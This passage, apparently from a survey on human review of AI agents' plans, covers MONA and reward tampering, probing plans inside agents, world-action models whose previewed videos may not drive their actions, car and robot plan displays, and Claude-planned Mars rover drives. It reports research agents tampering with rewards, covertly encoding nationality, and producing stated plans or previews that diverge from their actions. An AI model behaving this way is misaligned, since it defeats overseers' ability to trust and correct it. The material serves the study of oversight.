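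MONA also worked with a neural network, and it removed the tampering from a network that initially tampered every time. This is evidence that MONA changes what training rewards, and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering how to tamper. However, the approval in these experiments was unusually good because the researchers computed it from a policy that already did the task correctly. A real overseer would have to judge each move without such a policy.

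Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance. They doubt that it could have learned AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, because no overseer would have approved a move that expert players at first took for a mistake. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for existing systems. MONA also does not protect against a single action that wins approval it doesn't deserve.

### When approval depends on a simulated outcome

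MONA's protection depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model summarized loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one using only the summary. They built the data so that using nationality would improve the model's score. The model learned to reveal nationality through tone under ordinary training but not under MONA, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one.

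The researchers then changed how they approved the summaries. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, which made the decision, and used the score as the approval. Training still optimized only one step at a time, but nationality affected the decisions again. The model had learned to write summaries that influenced the fixed copy.

They rank six ways of setting approval, from the safest to the least safe:

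| What the overseer does | The main drawback |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer finished the task | Excludes good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Excludes good plans that the overseer can't understand |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team for the prediction | Forecasters may expect a trick to succeed and not mention it |
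| Finishes the task personally in a simulator and scores the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and scores the result | Rewards most of the tricks that ordinary training rewards |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and scores the result | Same as ordinary training |

Approving a plan by watching its rollout is similar to the setup in the fifth row, because the world model is the simulator and the rollout shows the result of the agent's own actions. Farquhar and colleagues think this gives up most of the benefit of MONA. Its one remaining advantage is that the agent gains nothing from tricks the simulator can't represent. For example, if the world model has never learned what happens when something covers the lens, it won't lead the planner to cover it.

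But simulated outcomes can also improve a person's judgment. Farquhar and colleagues describe a proposal by Liang and colleagues (2025) to show overseers the simulated result of an AI system's advice, so that they don't reward advice just for being pleasant to hear. This addresses bad single actions, which MONA can't prevent, but it makes approval depend on the outcome. The same tradeoff applies to the household robot, because showing the reviewer a rollout reveals the falling vase but also makes it possible for a plan to win approval by changing what the rollout shows.

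Farquhar and colleagues also advise making each step no larger than people can evaluate accurately. If a reviewer gives one verdict on an entire eight-action plan, the plan counts as a single step under MONA. The reviewer could then approve covering the camera and breaking the vase together, although they would have approved neither action alone.

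## Whether explicit planning makes an agent easier to read than a model-free policy

All these ways of reviewing predicted outcomes require an agent with a world model. If people could read a model-free policy's plans from its activations just as easily, a developer who cares about oversight would have less reason to build an explicit planner.

### What a separate model offers, and what it doesn't

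People can query an explicit model about actions the agent would never take. The household robot's owner could enter a route through the kitchen and see the predicted result, even if the planner had not evaluated that route. A model-free policy returns only the action it would take now.

The designers also know what each predicted state in a rollout represents, because they trained the model to predict the situation after one action, then after two. In a policy network, nobody knows beforehand which activations concern the future, or whether any do. The designers can also train a model to predict vases, whereas representing them doesn't help a policy trained only on reward.

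The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* takes this argument furthest, predicting that an advanced system's world model would be a separate module built from consistently formatted parts that stand for concepts people recognize. Researchers might then learn to read the whole world model at once, which the essay describes as more realistic than also learning to read the system's heuristics and goals.

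That prediction about how advanced systems will turn out is a conjecture, and MuZero doesn't fit it well. Its world model is a separate module, but people can't read its latent states without a decoder or probe. The other objection is that the rollouts may not determine the agent's action. In that case, someone who reads them would learn what the model predicts but not what the agent will do.

### Predicting four agents in Sokoban

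Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how much the internals of different agents reveal about their next moves. They trained four agents on Sokoban levels with four boxes, giving each 25 million moves of experience:

- **MuZero** plans by tree search in a learned model.
- **Thinker** also has a learned model, but it learns how to use the model instead of following a fixed search procedure.
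- **DRC** is a recurrent network that runs several internal steps before each move. It has no world model, but it plays better with more computation, so researchers suspected that it plans.
- **IMPALA** is a standard model-free agent that shows no sign of planning.

A trained network, rather than a person, predicted the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. The network always received the current picture of the board and the action the agent had just chosen. In the main test, it also received some of the agent's internals.

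It also had to predict whether the agent would stand on a blue tile within five steps. The researchers had painted a random empty square blue, which did not affect the game, so the tile represents a consequence that the reward ignores, like the broken vase.

| Agent | Internals given to the predictor | Effect on predicting five actions | Effect on predicting a visit to the blue tile |
|---|---|---|---|
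| MuZero | The rollout its search visited most | 40% → 87% correct | Clear improvement |
| Thinker | All its rollouts and a summary of its search | Gain similar to MuZero's | Clear improvement |
| DRC | Hidden states from every internal step | Moderate improvement | None |
| IMPALA | Its last convolutional layer | Moderate improvement | None |

If mistakes were independent, 87 percent accuracy over five actions would mean about 97 percent accuracy per action, and 40 percent would mean about 83 percent. Some mistakes are unavoidable because MuZero searches again after every move and may abandon the plan that the predictor used.

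The result for the blue tile depends on how Chung and colleagues trained the world models. They gave MuZero the same model architecture as Thinker, which predicts pictures of the board, and added a loss that penalized differences between the predicted and real pictures. MuZero's original loss would not have penalized the model for leaving out the tile. The added loss did not make the agents play worse. So the experiment supports explicit planning mainly because the designers could choose what the model was trained to predict.

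They suggest that the hidden states of DRC and IMPALA didn't help because those agents ignore a tile that has no effect on reward. This can't be the whole explanation, because the predictor could see the tile in the current picture and needed the hidden states only for the agent's route. Apparently they didn't provide the route in a form the predictor could combine with the picture.

The researchers also used simulation to predict DRC and IMPALA. They trained a separate world model alongside each agent, ran the agent's policy inside it for five steps, and gave the rollout to the predictor. Predictions of both the actions and the tile were even better than those made from MuZero's or Thinker's plans. The world models were nearly perfect and the policies always chose their most probable action, so the agents behaved almost the same in simulation as in the game.

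They then made the models worse by shrinking the network, making the game ignore a quarter of the agent's actions at random, or displaying the character up to one step from its true position. In the small model's predictions, a box passed through a wall and the blue tile disappeared. In the third case, the character vanished from the predicted picture. Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less with the planners' rollouts than with simulation. A flawed rollout still records what the planner intends to do, while a policy placed in a flawed simulation encounters states that were absent from its training and may behave differently. Neither method was consistently better for predicting visits to the tile.

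A developer with a very good model can therefore preview a model-free policy without turning it into a planner. But the policy must receive the same kind of input in simulation as in reality, which Chung and colleagues doubt is practical when the input is real camera video. They tested only one game and did not test whether a person can use a rollout as well as a network trained on up to 50,000 examples can.

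### Plans inside model-free agents

Later work on DRC shows that its hidden states contain more than the moderate improvement suggests. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used probes to find representations of the agent's future moves and their effects on the boxes, then confirmed by intervention that the agent uses them. Positions in the network's memory correspond to squares on the board, so researchers can draw the plan as a map. In one example, the agent begins planning to push a box up, right and then down to a target. Its planning resembles a search forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The paper describes the agent as having an "implicit" model of the game good enough to plan with, although nobody trained it to predict anything.

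*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) relies mostly on a probe that reads the direction in which boxes will leave each square. The resulting map leaves out which box the agent will push next and how it will walk there, so the researchers trained further probes for those, which were also accurate. On 6.9 percent of the levels tested, the network succeeded only when it had six steps to think first, and on 2.2 percent it succeeded only without them. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the mechanism that builds the plan.

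Chess provides similar evidence. Leela Chess Zero has a policy network that can choose a move from the current position without a search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) tested it on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. Replacing the network's activations at the squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of next move. The paper did not establish how the network looks ahead, or whether it compares several lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that this behavior varies greatly between positions.

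Even a correct reading of this look-ahead may not predict the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the chess analyses on puzzles whose solutions the network seems to find and then "forget". It concludes that learned priors override the look-ahead, so a reviewer who read the look-ahead in such a case would expect a move that the network doesn't play.

People can evidently read some plans inside model-free agents, but it takes much more work than playing back a rollout. Both games have a fixed, fully visible board, and the researchers knew which facts to probe for, such as the direction of a push. A household robot's policy has no such board. Someone would have to search each new network for its plans, and would still find nothing about the vase if the policy had learned to ignore it.

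### The order of video and action

Many recent robot systems fall between the planners described so far and ordinary model-free policies. These world-action models generate both a video of the future and the robot's actions. They usually predict the video from the current image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the tray", without comparing several candidate actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes some systems that generate the video explicitly and others that use video prediction only as a training task.

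Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWAM*, built four versions of one system that differ only in the order of generation and in whether the future video and actions can influence each other. They tested all four on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm:

| Version | How it generates video and action | What the video is | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video-then-action | Completes the video, then derives actions from it | A proposal for the actions to carry out | 98.6% |
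| Action-then-video | Chooses the actions, then predicts their result | A forecast for those actions | 96.8% |
| Joint | Generates both at once, each influencing the other | Partly a proposal, partly a forecast | 97.6% |
| Decoupled | Generates each without access to the other | A separate guess about the future | 98.0% |

The decoupled version did about as well as the rest, even though its generated video can't affect the actions. A high success rate is therefore no evidence that a robot acts on the video it shows.

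A reviewer can be worse off when an agent generates a video before choosing its actions than when it chooses the actions first, even though starting with the video sounds like planning. Suppose the household robot generates a video of itself passing the bookshelf with the vase still standing, then derives arm movements from it. Nothing in this procedure checks whether those movements would knock over the vase. If the robot instead chooses the movements first and then generates a video that predicts their consequences, the video doesn't influence the choice, but a reviewer can still use it to stop the robot.

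A forecast is useful only if it depends on the action. Yu and colleagues tested this with a separately trained model that predicts video from supplied actions. They ran 16 different action sequences in a simulator from each of 160 starting points, then checked whether the model's video for each sequence was closer to that sequence's true outcome than to the other 15. A model trained only on demonstrations passed 21.1 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance, so most of its previews would have matched some other action better than the one the robot was about to take. Training on alternative actions from the same starting points raised the pass rate to 71.3 percent. When the test used only two possible outcomes, this training raised accuracy from 68.3 to 93.6 percent.

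A further experiment shows how much the robot's success depends on the step from video to action. The researchers adapted the video predictor to four new tasks and combined it with different inverse dynamics models, which work out the actions that would turn one image into the next. The robot succeeded 21.5 percent of the time with a model trained only on demonstrations, and 84.0 percent of the time with one also trained on alternative actions. Both versions used the same video predictor, so a reviewer would have had little chance of telling them apart by their videos.

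### Altering the imagined future

Researchers can test whether a generated video affects the action by altering only the video. *What Matters in Designing World Action Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on two world-action models whose action parts have access to the generated future. One test mixed noise into the latent states of the future frames, and another swapped the order of the two frames.

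| Change to the imagined future | Change in predicted actions | Loss of success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise, familiar or altered scenes | Under 1% | No substantial loss |
| Reversed order, familiar scenes | 2.3–2.4% | 6–11 |
| Reversed order, altered scenes | 12.8–14.4% | 24–32 |

The generated future does influence these agents, but mainly through the order of events. A reviewer looks mostly at the content, such as whether the vase is upright, and the agents tolerated a lot of damage to that content. Even the strongest noise left part of the original signal, so the test doesn't prove that the content is irrelevant. By contrast, Agima's success rate fell nearly to zero when its designers blanked its images. How much a preview guides the action therefore has to be measured for each system.

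Some systems can act without generating video. According to *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models* (2026), Fast-WAM learns to predict video during training but doesn't generate any when it acts, and it still performs competitively. *iWAM* (2026) runs its video model once and passes the intermediate activations to the part that chooses actions, without producing the predicted video. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) mentions another system that can leave out the video at deployment.

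*Utility-WAM* (2026) found that imagined futures sometimes make the robot's actions worse. It adds a small network that predicts whether generating a video will improve the action and skips the video otherwise, which avoids up to 75.5 percent of video generation and reduces delay by 38 percent. Skipping these videos makes sense for control, but the network's prediction doesn't account for whether a person might need them. If the robot skipped the video when passing the bookshelf, a person would get no preview of the falling vase.

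### Videos that look better than the actions

In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often a convincing video leads to successful actions. They used two video models, Cosmos and Wan2.2, to generate videos of a robot completing simulated tasks that were not in the models' robot training data. A separate inverse dynamics model computed the arm movements from the frames, and a simulated robot carried them out. Three people judged each video without knowing which model had made it or how the execution had gone.

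| Source of the video | Task looked complete | Task succeeded when executed | Looked complete, among executions that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 94.5% | 57.5% | 90.6% |
| Cosmos | 67.5% | 0.5% | 67.3% |
| Wan2.2 | 65.0% | 0.5% | 64.8% |
| Cosmos, with extra training | 81.0% | 52.0% | 65.6% |
| Wan2.2, with extra training | 77.5% | 47.0% | 61.3% |

The row for real recordings shows that recovering actions from images is itself unreliable. To separate this problem from faults in the videos, the researchers selected 300 cases in which replaying the recorded actions worked. In these cases, actions recovered from the real images succeeded 93.7 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for actions recovered from generated images. A different method of recovering the actions gave 3 percent, so most of the failures come from the generated videos.

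The faults can be too small for a person to see. When Zhao and colleagues shifted the area around the gripper and object by four pixels in real recordings, the success rate fell from 75.5 to 23 percent, but people still judged 86 percent of the videos plausible. A comparable edit to the background left the success rate at 72.5 percent. An error of a few pixels at the household robot's elbow could likewise determine whether the vase falls.

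The extra training penalized videos whose recovered actions differed from the real ones. It made about half the videos executable. But nearly two-thirds of the plans that still failed looked complete, almost as many as before, so a reviewer who approved every video that looked complete would catch only about a third of the failures.

These numbers don't apply directly to a finished world-action model, because the actions came from a separate network rather than the system's own action component, and the tasks were unfamiliar. After 50 demonstrations of each new task, actions recovered from Cosmos's videos succeeded 54.2 percent of the time, close to the 57.2 percent for real recordings.

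In familiar scenes, a model's predicted video can be accurate enough to expose a bad action. *GreenWAM* (2026) examined 20 randomly chosen failures in such scenes and found that the model had correctly predicted the outcome in 19, such as a block that the gripper never releases. A person who saw those videos could have stopped the robot. In scenes with a changed appearance, 13 of 20 failures came from perception errors. For example, the system picked up the wrong object and had predicted that it would.

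The system had predicted those 19 failures and carried out the actions anyway. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) suggests one way this can happen. Probes could read the outcome of a candidate action about as well from the imagined future as from the real one, but the part of the network that scored the candidates lost the information. A person looking at the imagined frames in such a system could reject plans that the agent would accept based on its own scores.

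Software can at least check that the action and the video agree. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) infers the robot's motion from the imagined video and compares it with the proposed commands. The check would catch a mismatch if the video showed the arm going around the sofa but the commands sent it past the bookshelf. It doesn't establish that the vase will stay upright, since the video and the commands may be based on the same mistake. *Cycle WAM* (2026), which trains video and actions to match, warns that they can agree and still misrepresent geometry or contact.

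### Agents that neglect their simulator

An agent may also have a simulator and hardly use it. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) let nine models that process images and text try an action in simulation before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm and playing Sokoban. For these tasks the simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were always correct.

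| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Average success without it → with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% → 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% → 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% → 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% → 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% → 34% |

Of the nine models, two improved on average, one stayed the same and six got worse. Requiring the models to simulate before acting lowered average performance further on every task. Tasks with more simulator calls also had lower success rates, probably in part because struggling models kept calling the simulator. Qian and colleagues describe models that got stuck in loops, misread the predicted outcome, or simulated only the action they already favored, which can reinforce a wrong guess.

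All nine models are old by late-2026 standards, and a more recent test is more encouraging. *CivWorldBench* (2026) used language models as world models to advise an agent in a strategy game, and both groups of agents that received advice had higher average scores by turn 210. In one case, the agent had mistaken a conditional risk of losing for a certainty. After advice from Opus corrected this error, the agent spent its remaining gold on one fortified defender and saved two cities. Another adviser, Sol, recommended raising taxes to pay for defenses against an attack that never came.

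Agents' written plans also match their actions only loosely. *CivBench* (2026) tracked the commitments that language agents wrote down while playing Civilization VI. The agents carried out 57.7 percent of them within ten turns and 63.4 percent within twenty, with partly executed commitments counted as half. It may have been sensible to drop some of the others as the game changed. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studied models that write out both their reasoning and a planned trajectory. After ordinary fine-tuning, a judging model rated the two fully consistent in 27.7 percent of cases. Training for accurate trajectories raised this to 43.4 percent, and training with a judge's ratings raised it to 57.5 percent with nearly the same accuracy.

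Separate software can run each action the agent proposes in the world model, show the reviewer the predicted result, and send that same action to the motors if the reviewer approves. The agent never sees the simulation, so it can't misread it or get stuck in a loop. This works for a model-free policy as well as for a planner, as long as the world model predicts the action's effects correctly. A planner can also show the alternatives it rejected and the later steps in its plan.

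## Plan displays in cars, robots and rovers

Drivers, robot operators and rover engineers already look at machines' plans before or during execution. Most of their displays show where the machine will move but don't predict what will happen as a result. The person has to work that out by comparing the planned path with the road, the workbench or the terrain.

### What drivers and passengers see

When a driver turns on Tesla's driver-assistance software, a blue line on the touchscreen shows the car's path, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. In an older Model Y manual, Tesla says the screen also shows the road and the objects the car has detected. The car doesn't wait for the driver to approve the line, so a driver who disagrees has to override the car. Tesla says that if the driver hasn't entered a destination, the car may choose the most probable path. The line may then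 be the first sign of where the car is heading.

The term "driving path" doesn't specify whether the line is the exact trajectory that controls the steering or a simplified drawing of it. Similarly, if a cyclist on the road doesn't appear on the screen, the driver can't tell whether the car failed to detect the cyclist or the drawing software left out an object that the driving software is using. A reviewer has the same problem when a ball is missing from a decoded image.

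Waymo's driverless taxis also show passengers a drawing of the car's surroundings and route. Passengers can ask the car to pull over, but nobody expects them to supervise its driving or approve its maneuvers. The display mainly helps them understand what the car is doing.

Tesla's Navigate on Autopilot, an older feature, let drivers choose whether the car needed their confirmation before each lane change. Drivers who turned confirmation off could choose a chime, a vibration, both or neither as notice. The Model 3 manual warned that lane changes could happen "quickly and suddenly" with confirmation turned off.

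### Rules for announcing a maneuver

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has written this choice into its rules for driver assistance. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers systems that help with steering and speed while the driver remains responsible for the car. It recognizes three kinds of maneuver, which differ in what happens when the driver doesn't respond:

| Kind of maneuver | The driver's part | If the driver does nothing |
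|---|---|---|
| Driver-initiated | Commands it | The car doesn't start it |
| Driver-confirmed | Sees a proposal and confirms it | The car doesn't start it |
| System-initiated | Gets notice and can reject it | The car goes ahead |

Suppose a car proposes 100 lane changes, five of them unsafe, and the driver overlooks one proposal in five. If the driver must confirm each lane change, the 20 overlooked proposals are not carried out, including an average of one unsafe one. If the car only has to give notice, all 20 go ahead. Requiring confirmation prevents one unsafe lane change on average but also stops 19 safe ones, as long as drivers look before they confirm.

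Even after the driver confirms a maneuver, the car must not start it unless the target lane is clear and the reason for the maneuver still exists, because conditions may have changed since the approval. A household robot could follow the same rule by checking the approved route around the sofa for obstacles, such as a toy, just before it sets off.

The original regulation left the detailed rules for system-initiated maneuvers blank. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, delegates later voted to delete the regulation's references to them to avoid misinterpretation. Separate amendments, binding since 26 September 2025 (United Nations, 2025), allow such maneuvers on highways. The car must display its intended maneuver early enough for the driver to understand both the maneuver and the traffic. It must also announce a lane change in a second way, such as by sound, unless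 it has determined that the driver saw the message. The turn signal does not count as notice. If the driver rejects a maneuver, the car may not start the same one again unless circumstances change or a collision is imminent.

A car can display its plan to move left without displaying the predicted outcome. The driver then has to judge from the mirrors and windows whether the move is safe.

A further proposal would allow system-initiated maneuvers on ordinary roads, and also while the car isn't asking drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that a UN working party adopted the draft in January and sent it for a vote in June 2026. Norway's representative objected that it might make assistance systems too similar to fully automated ones. China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The task force's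 chair answered that each new version adds uses and is not meant to correct safety problems in the last. The working party's chair invited all delegations to send safety data.

### A trajectory with a written reason

Some driving systems generate a written reason for each plan. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 takes in images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion, generates a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, and then outputs a trajectory. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), the trajectory has 64 future positions spaced a tenth of a second apart. It therefore covers 6.4 seconds, or about 190 meters at a highway speed of 30 meters per second.

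NVIDIA designed the explanations to avoid common faults in earlier training data. Some earlier explanations gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, instead of a concrete decision. Others named superficial causes like sunny weather, or mentioned events the driver could not yet have seen, because the person or program labeling the clip had watched all of it. In NVIDIA's tests, the system planned up to 12 percent more accurately in difficult cases than a version that output only trajectories. In simulation, it left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters.

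It is less clear how well the reason accounts for the trajectory. NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the two agree and reports a 37 percent improvement in consistency, but that figure doesn't show how often they still disagree. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the part that generates the trajectory has access, at every layer, to the language model's stored activations for the whole input, including the camera images, as well as for the written reason. The text can therefore influence the trajectory without determining it. For example, the system might write that it is slowing for a pedestrian when the braking depends mostly on a parked van in the images. A developer could test for this by altering only the text, as researchers have done with the imagined videos of world-action models.

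A driver can't use the system's written reasoning to approve the plan in advance, because the system produces its output in 99 milliseconds. NVIDIA suggests that the reasoning could support automatic safety checks and monitoring while the car drives, and engineers could also read it after an incident. The trajectory contains only the car's own future positions, so it doesn't show whether a pedestrian will step back or keep walking.

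### Previewing a robot arm's motion

Robot operators have more time. An arm can stand still while someone inspects its next motion, usually in this order:

1. A motion planner computes the path as a sequence of joint positions.
2. Software draws the arm in those positions, either inside a 3D model of the workspace or over the operator's view of the real one.
3. The operator looks at the path from several angles and changes it, cancels it or presses "execute".
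4. The controller moves the real arm through the same joint positions.

The drawing of the arm in step 2 comes directly from the plan the controller will use. The drawing of its surroundings may be less reliable, because a monitor can show only what a sensor has captured. A simulator also predicts how the machine will move under gravity and over terrain. *Robot Operating System 2* (2022) describes how operators of VIPER, a NASA rover designed for the Moon, were to simulate each move before executing it. VIPER's engineers could not reproduce lunar conditions on Earth, so they added the Moon's gravity, lighting and terrain to the simulator, along with camera lens flare.

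Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, tested whether such previews help people spot errors. They asked 32 people to judge whether a robot arm would hit blocks on a table. Each person judged the same 14 motions in three ways. With a headset, they saw the planned path drawn over the real table. With a monitor, they saw the path among a cloud of points from a depth sensor and could move the viewpoint with a keyboard and mouse. Without a preview, they watched the arm move and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision.

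| Measure | Headset | Monitor | No preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 76% | 66% | 60% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.79 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average time per judgment | 12.0 s | 19.4 s | Not comparable |
| Reported workload (0–100) | 35 | 42 | 37 |
| Felt able to predict collisions (1–7) | 5.3 | 3.4 | 4.1 |

The measure d′ separates the ability to detect collisions from a habit of answering "collision". It is the difference between two standardized rates:

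d′ = z(share of real collisions flagged) − z(share of safe motions flagged)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations of a normal distribution. A person who flags 80 percent of collisions and 20 percent of safe motions has a d′ of 1.68. A more cautious person who flags 93 percent of collisions but also 42 percent of safe motions has the same d′, because the extra caution doesn't make that person any better at telling the two apart. Guessing gives zero.

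The headset was significantly better than both alternatives on accuracy and d′. It also cut the time per judgment by 38 percent compared with the monitor, although the paper's abstract gives the reduction as 62 percent. The monitor showed the controller's exact plan but was not significantly better than having no preview. Many participants found it cumbersome and confusing to move the viewpoint with a mouse.

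Practice may have helped participants with both displays, because they always did the part without a preview first and then saw the same motions again. This makes the monitor's result look even worse. The comparison between headset and monitor is fairer than the comparison with no preview because Rosen and colleagues alternated the order of the two displays.

Operators still made many errors even with the headset. Suppose a planner proposes 100 motions, 10 of which would hit something, and the operator judges both the colliding and the safe motions correctly 76 percent of the time. The operator would approve two or three of the colliding motions and reject about 22 of the safe ones. Real workspaces may be easier, since Rosen and colleagues arranged the blocks so that no single viewpoint showed them all clearly.

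People's confidence or trust in a display is a poor substitute for these error rates, because it doesn't show whether they catch more bad plans. With the monitor, participants felt slightly less able to predict collisions than without a preview but were slightly more accurate, though neither difference was significant. Rosen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which robots signaled their direction with lights or displays, which raised people's trust and confidence but did not significantly improve communication of the detailed path.

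Rosen and colleagues' experiment also doesn't show whether a preview helps people take over by stopping a moving arm sooner, because the arm moved only in the condition without a preview. Later work on mixed reality for communication between people and robots includes *Mixed Reality as Communication Medium for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022).

For the household robot, a headset could draw the planned path of the elbow over the real bookshelf. The owner would see the path pass through the real vase even if the world model had never represented it. This avoids some of the problems with decoders and latent states, but only for hazards that are already in view and that simple contact would trigger. The drawing would not show a second vase toppling after the first, or the cat walking into the room. Rosen and colleagues' headset also failed to hide the virtual arm when it passed behind a real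 object, so a reviewer could misjudge which was in front.

### The Perseverance drives

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world. Anthropic's AI model Claude planned the drives, and engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, reviewed its plans.

Human planners cannot supervise a Mars rover during a drive, because a signal takes between about 4 and 24 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*). They therefore normally draw the route in advance as a series of waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart, and see the result only later. In 2009 the rover Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

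JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describe how the team prepared the two drives:

1. Engineers gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover.
2. Claude analyzed photographs taken from orbit and data on the slope of the ground, and identified features such as boulder fields and sand ripples.
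3. It joined ten-meter segments into a path, reviewed and revised its own waypoints, and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language.
4. Engineers ran the commands through a "digital twin", a virtual replica of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables.
5. They reviewed the route and made small changes.
6. They sent the commands, and the rover drove 210 meters on the first day and 246 on the second.

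One change in step 5 was to divide the route more finely through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers did this because pictures from the rover's own cameras, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did. Anthropic credits the correction to these pictures, not to the simulation. Giving reviewers information that the planner lacks is more useful than having them look again at the same data.

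The simulator was also separate from the planner. JPL already used it for the rover's daily work, and it didn't depend on Claude's expectations about the terrain. Suppose a planner overlooks a dangerous feature on 5 routes in 100. A preview based on the planner's own picture of the terrain would miss all five. A separate simulator that misses one hazard in ten, independently of the planner, would reduce the undetected cases to 1 route in 200. The benefit would be smaller if the planner and simulator used the same faulty map. JPL says the simulation checked that the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software, which is no evidence that the ground is firm. Anthropic says it also projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards.

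Perseverance's AutoNav software maps the ground as the rover drives and chooses its own course between waypoints, so the engineers didn't approve every turn of the wheels. A map of the second drive in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers planned the first stretch from the rover's own images. It also marks "keep-in zones", and AutoNav may choose routes only inside them. These zones set in advance how far the rover may depart from the approved plan when it replans. The household robot's owner could likewise approve a strip of floor around the sofa and let the robot choose its steps within it.

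By October 2026, Perseverance had driven more than 90 percent of its 45 kilometers with AutoNav evaluating the terrain, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). After a drive, planners can replay the options AutoNav considered at each moment to understand why it chose one path over the others. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows these options as black lines in front of the rover. The replay comes too late for planners to reject the path, but it can inform the next plan.

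The drives are weak evidence about how well the review catches dangerous plans. There were only two, both plans needed only small changes, and the account of those changes comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the model. To measure the engineers' error rate, someone would have to give them some routes with known faults.

### Where previews work

The plans differ in how much time people have and in what they can do about them:

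| Preview | Who sees it | How far ahead | Approval | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's blue line | Driver | The path just ahead | None; the driver can override | A drawing of the driving path |
| Driver-confirmed maneuver | Driver | One maneuver | Required | A proposal, without its predicted result |
| System-initiated maneuver | Driver | One maneuver | None; the driver can reject it | A notice, without the predicted result |
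| Alpamayo-R1's output | Engineers or monitoring software | About 6 seconds | None | The planned trajectory and a written reason |
| Arm path in a headset | Operator | One complete motion | Before "execute" | The planned joint positions |
| Perseverance simulation | JPL engineers | One drive | Required | A separate simulation of the actual commands |

A car traveling at 30 meters per second covers 210 meters, the length of the first Mars drive, in seven seconds. The rover's engineers had far longer to look at that drive. *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up* (2021) explains that Mars teams usually plan about one Martian day at a time and compare simulation results before writing the final commands. The mission that includes Perseverance aimed to complete its planning in five hours, according to *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019).

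The rover's drives also show that how long a preview stays useful depends on how long the things it relies on stay predictable, not simply on time or distance. The second drive took two and a half hours, but the rocks didn't move, so a route that was clear in the morning was still clear in the afternoon. In traffic, a forecast can be out of date after two seconds because another driver has braked.

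Plan displays are also more useful when engineers understand the physics well. They can compute an arm's path from its joint angles and a rover's tilt from the slope of the ground. Loose sand, which trapped the Mars rover Spirit, is harder to predict, and learned video simulators often misplace objects once something touches them. In such cases, a reviewer has more reason to ask for a new observation or a small test movement than to watch the preview again.

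The reviewer also has to be able to see the hazard. People could see the blocks on Rosen and colleagues' table and the ripples in the rover's pictures, but a path drawn over a wet floor doesn't show how slippery the floor is.

Finally, the reviewer needs time to refuse and a safe alternative if they do. The rover's team loses only some time by rejecting a route, because a parked rover is in no danger from waiting. Requiring confirmation for a lane change works because the car can usually stay in its lane, but it would be a bad rule for emergency braking. The household robot is more like the rover, because it can stand still with the glass of water while its owner looks at the shelf.

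## Long plans and the reviewer's attention

The owner can make the household robot wait for as long as it takes to look at the shelf, but may not keep looking carefully. Suppose the robot has to tidy the whole house, which takes 500 actions instead of eight, and that every prediction is correct and every picture clear. Suppose also that one action in 100 would do damage, and that the owner overlooks one in five of the damaging actions and has the rest removed. The chance that the plan still contains a damaging action is then 1.6 percent for eight actions and 63 percent for 500.

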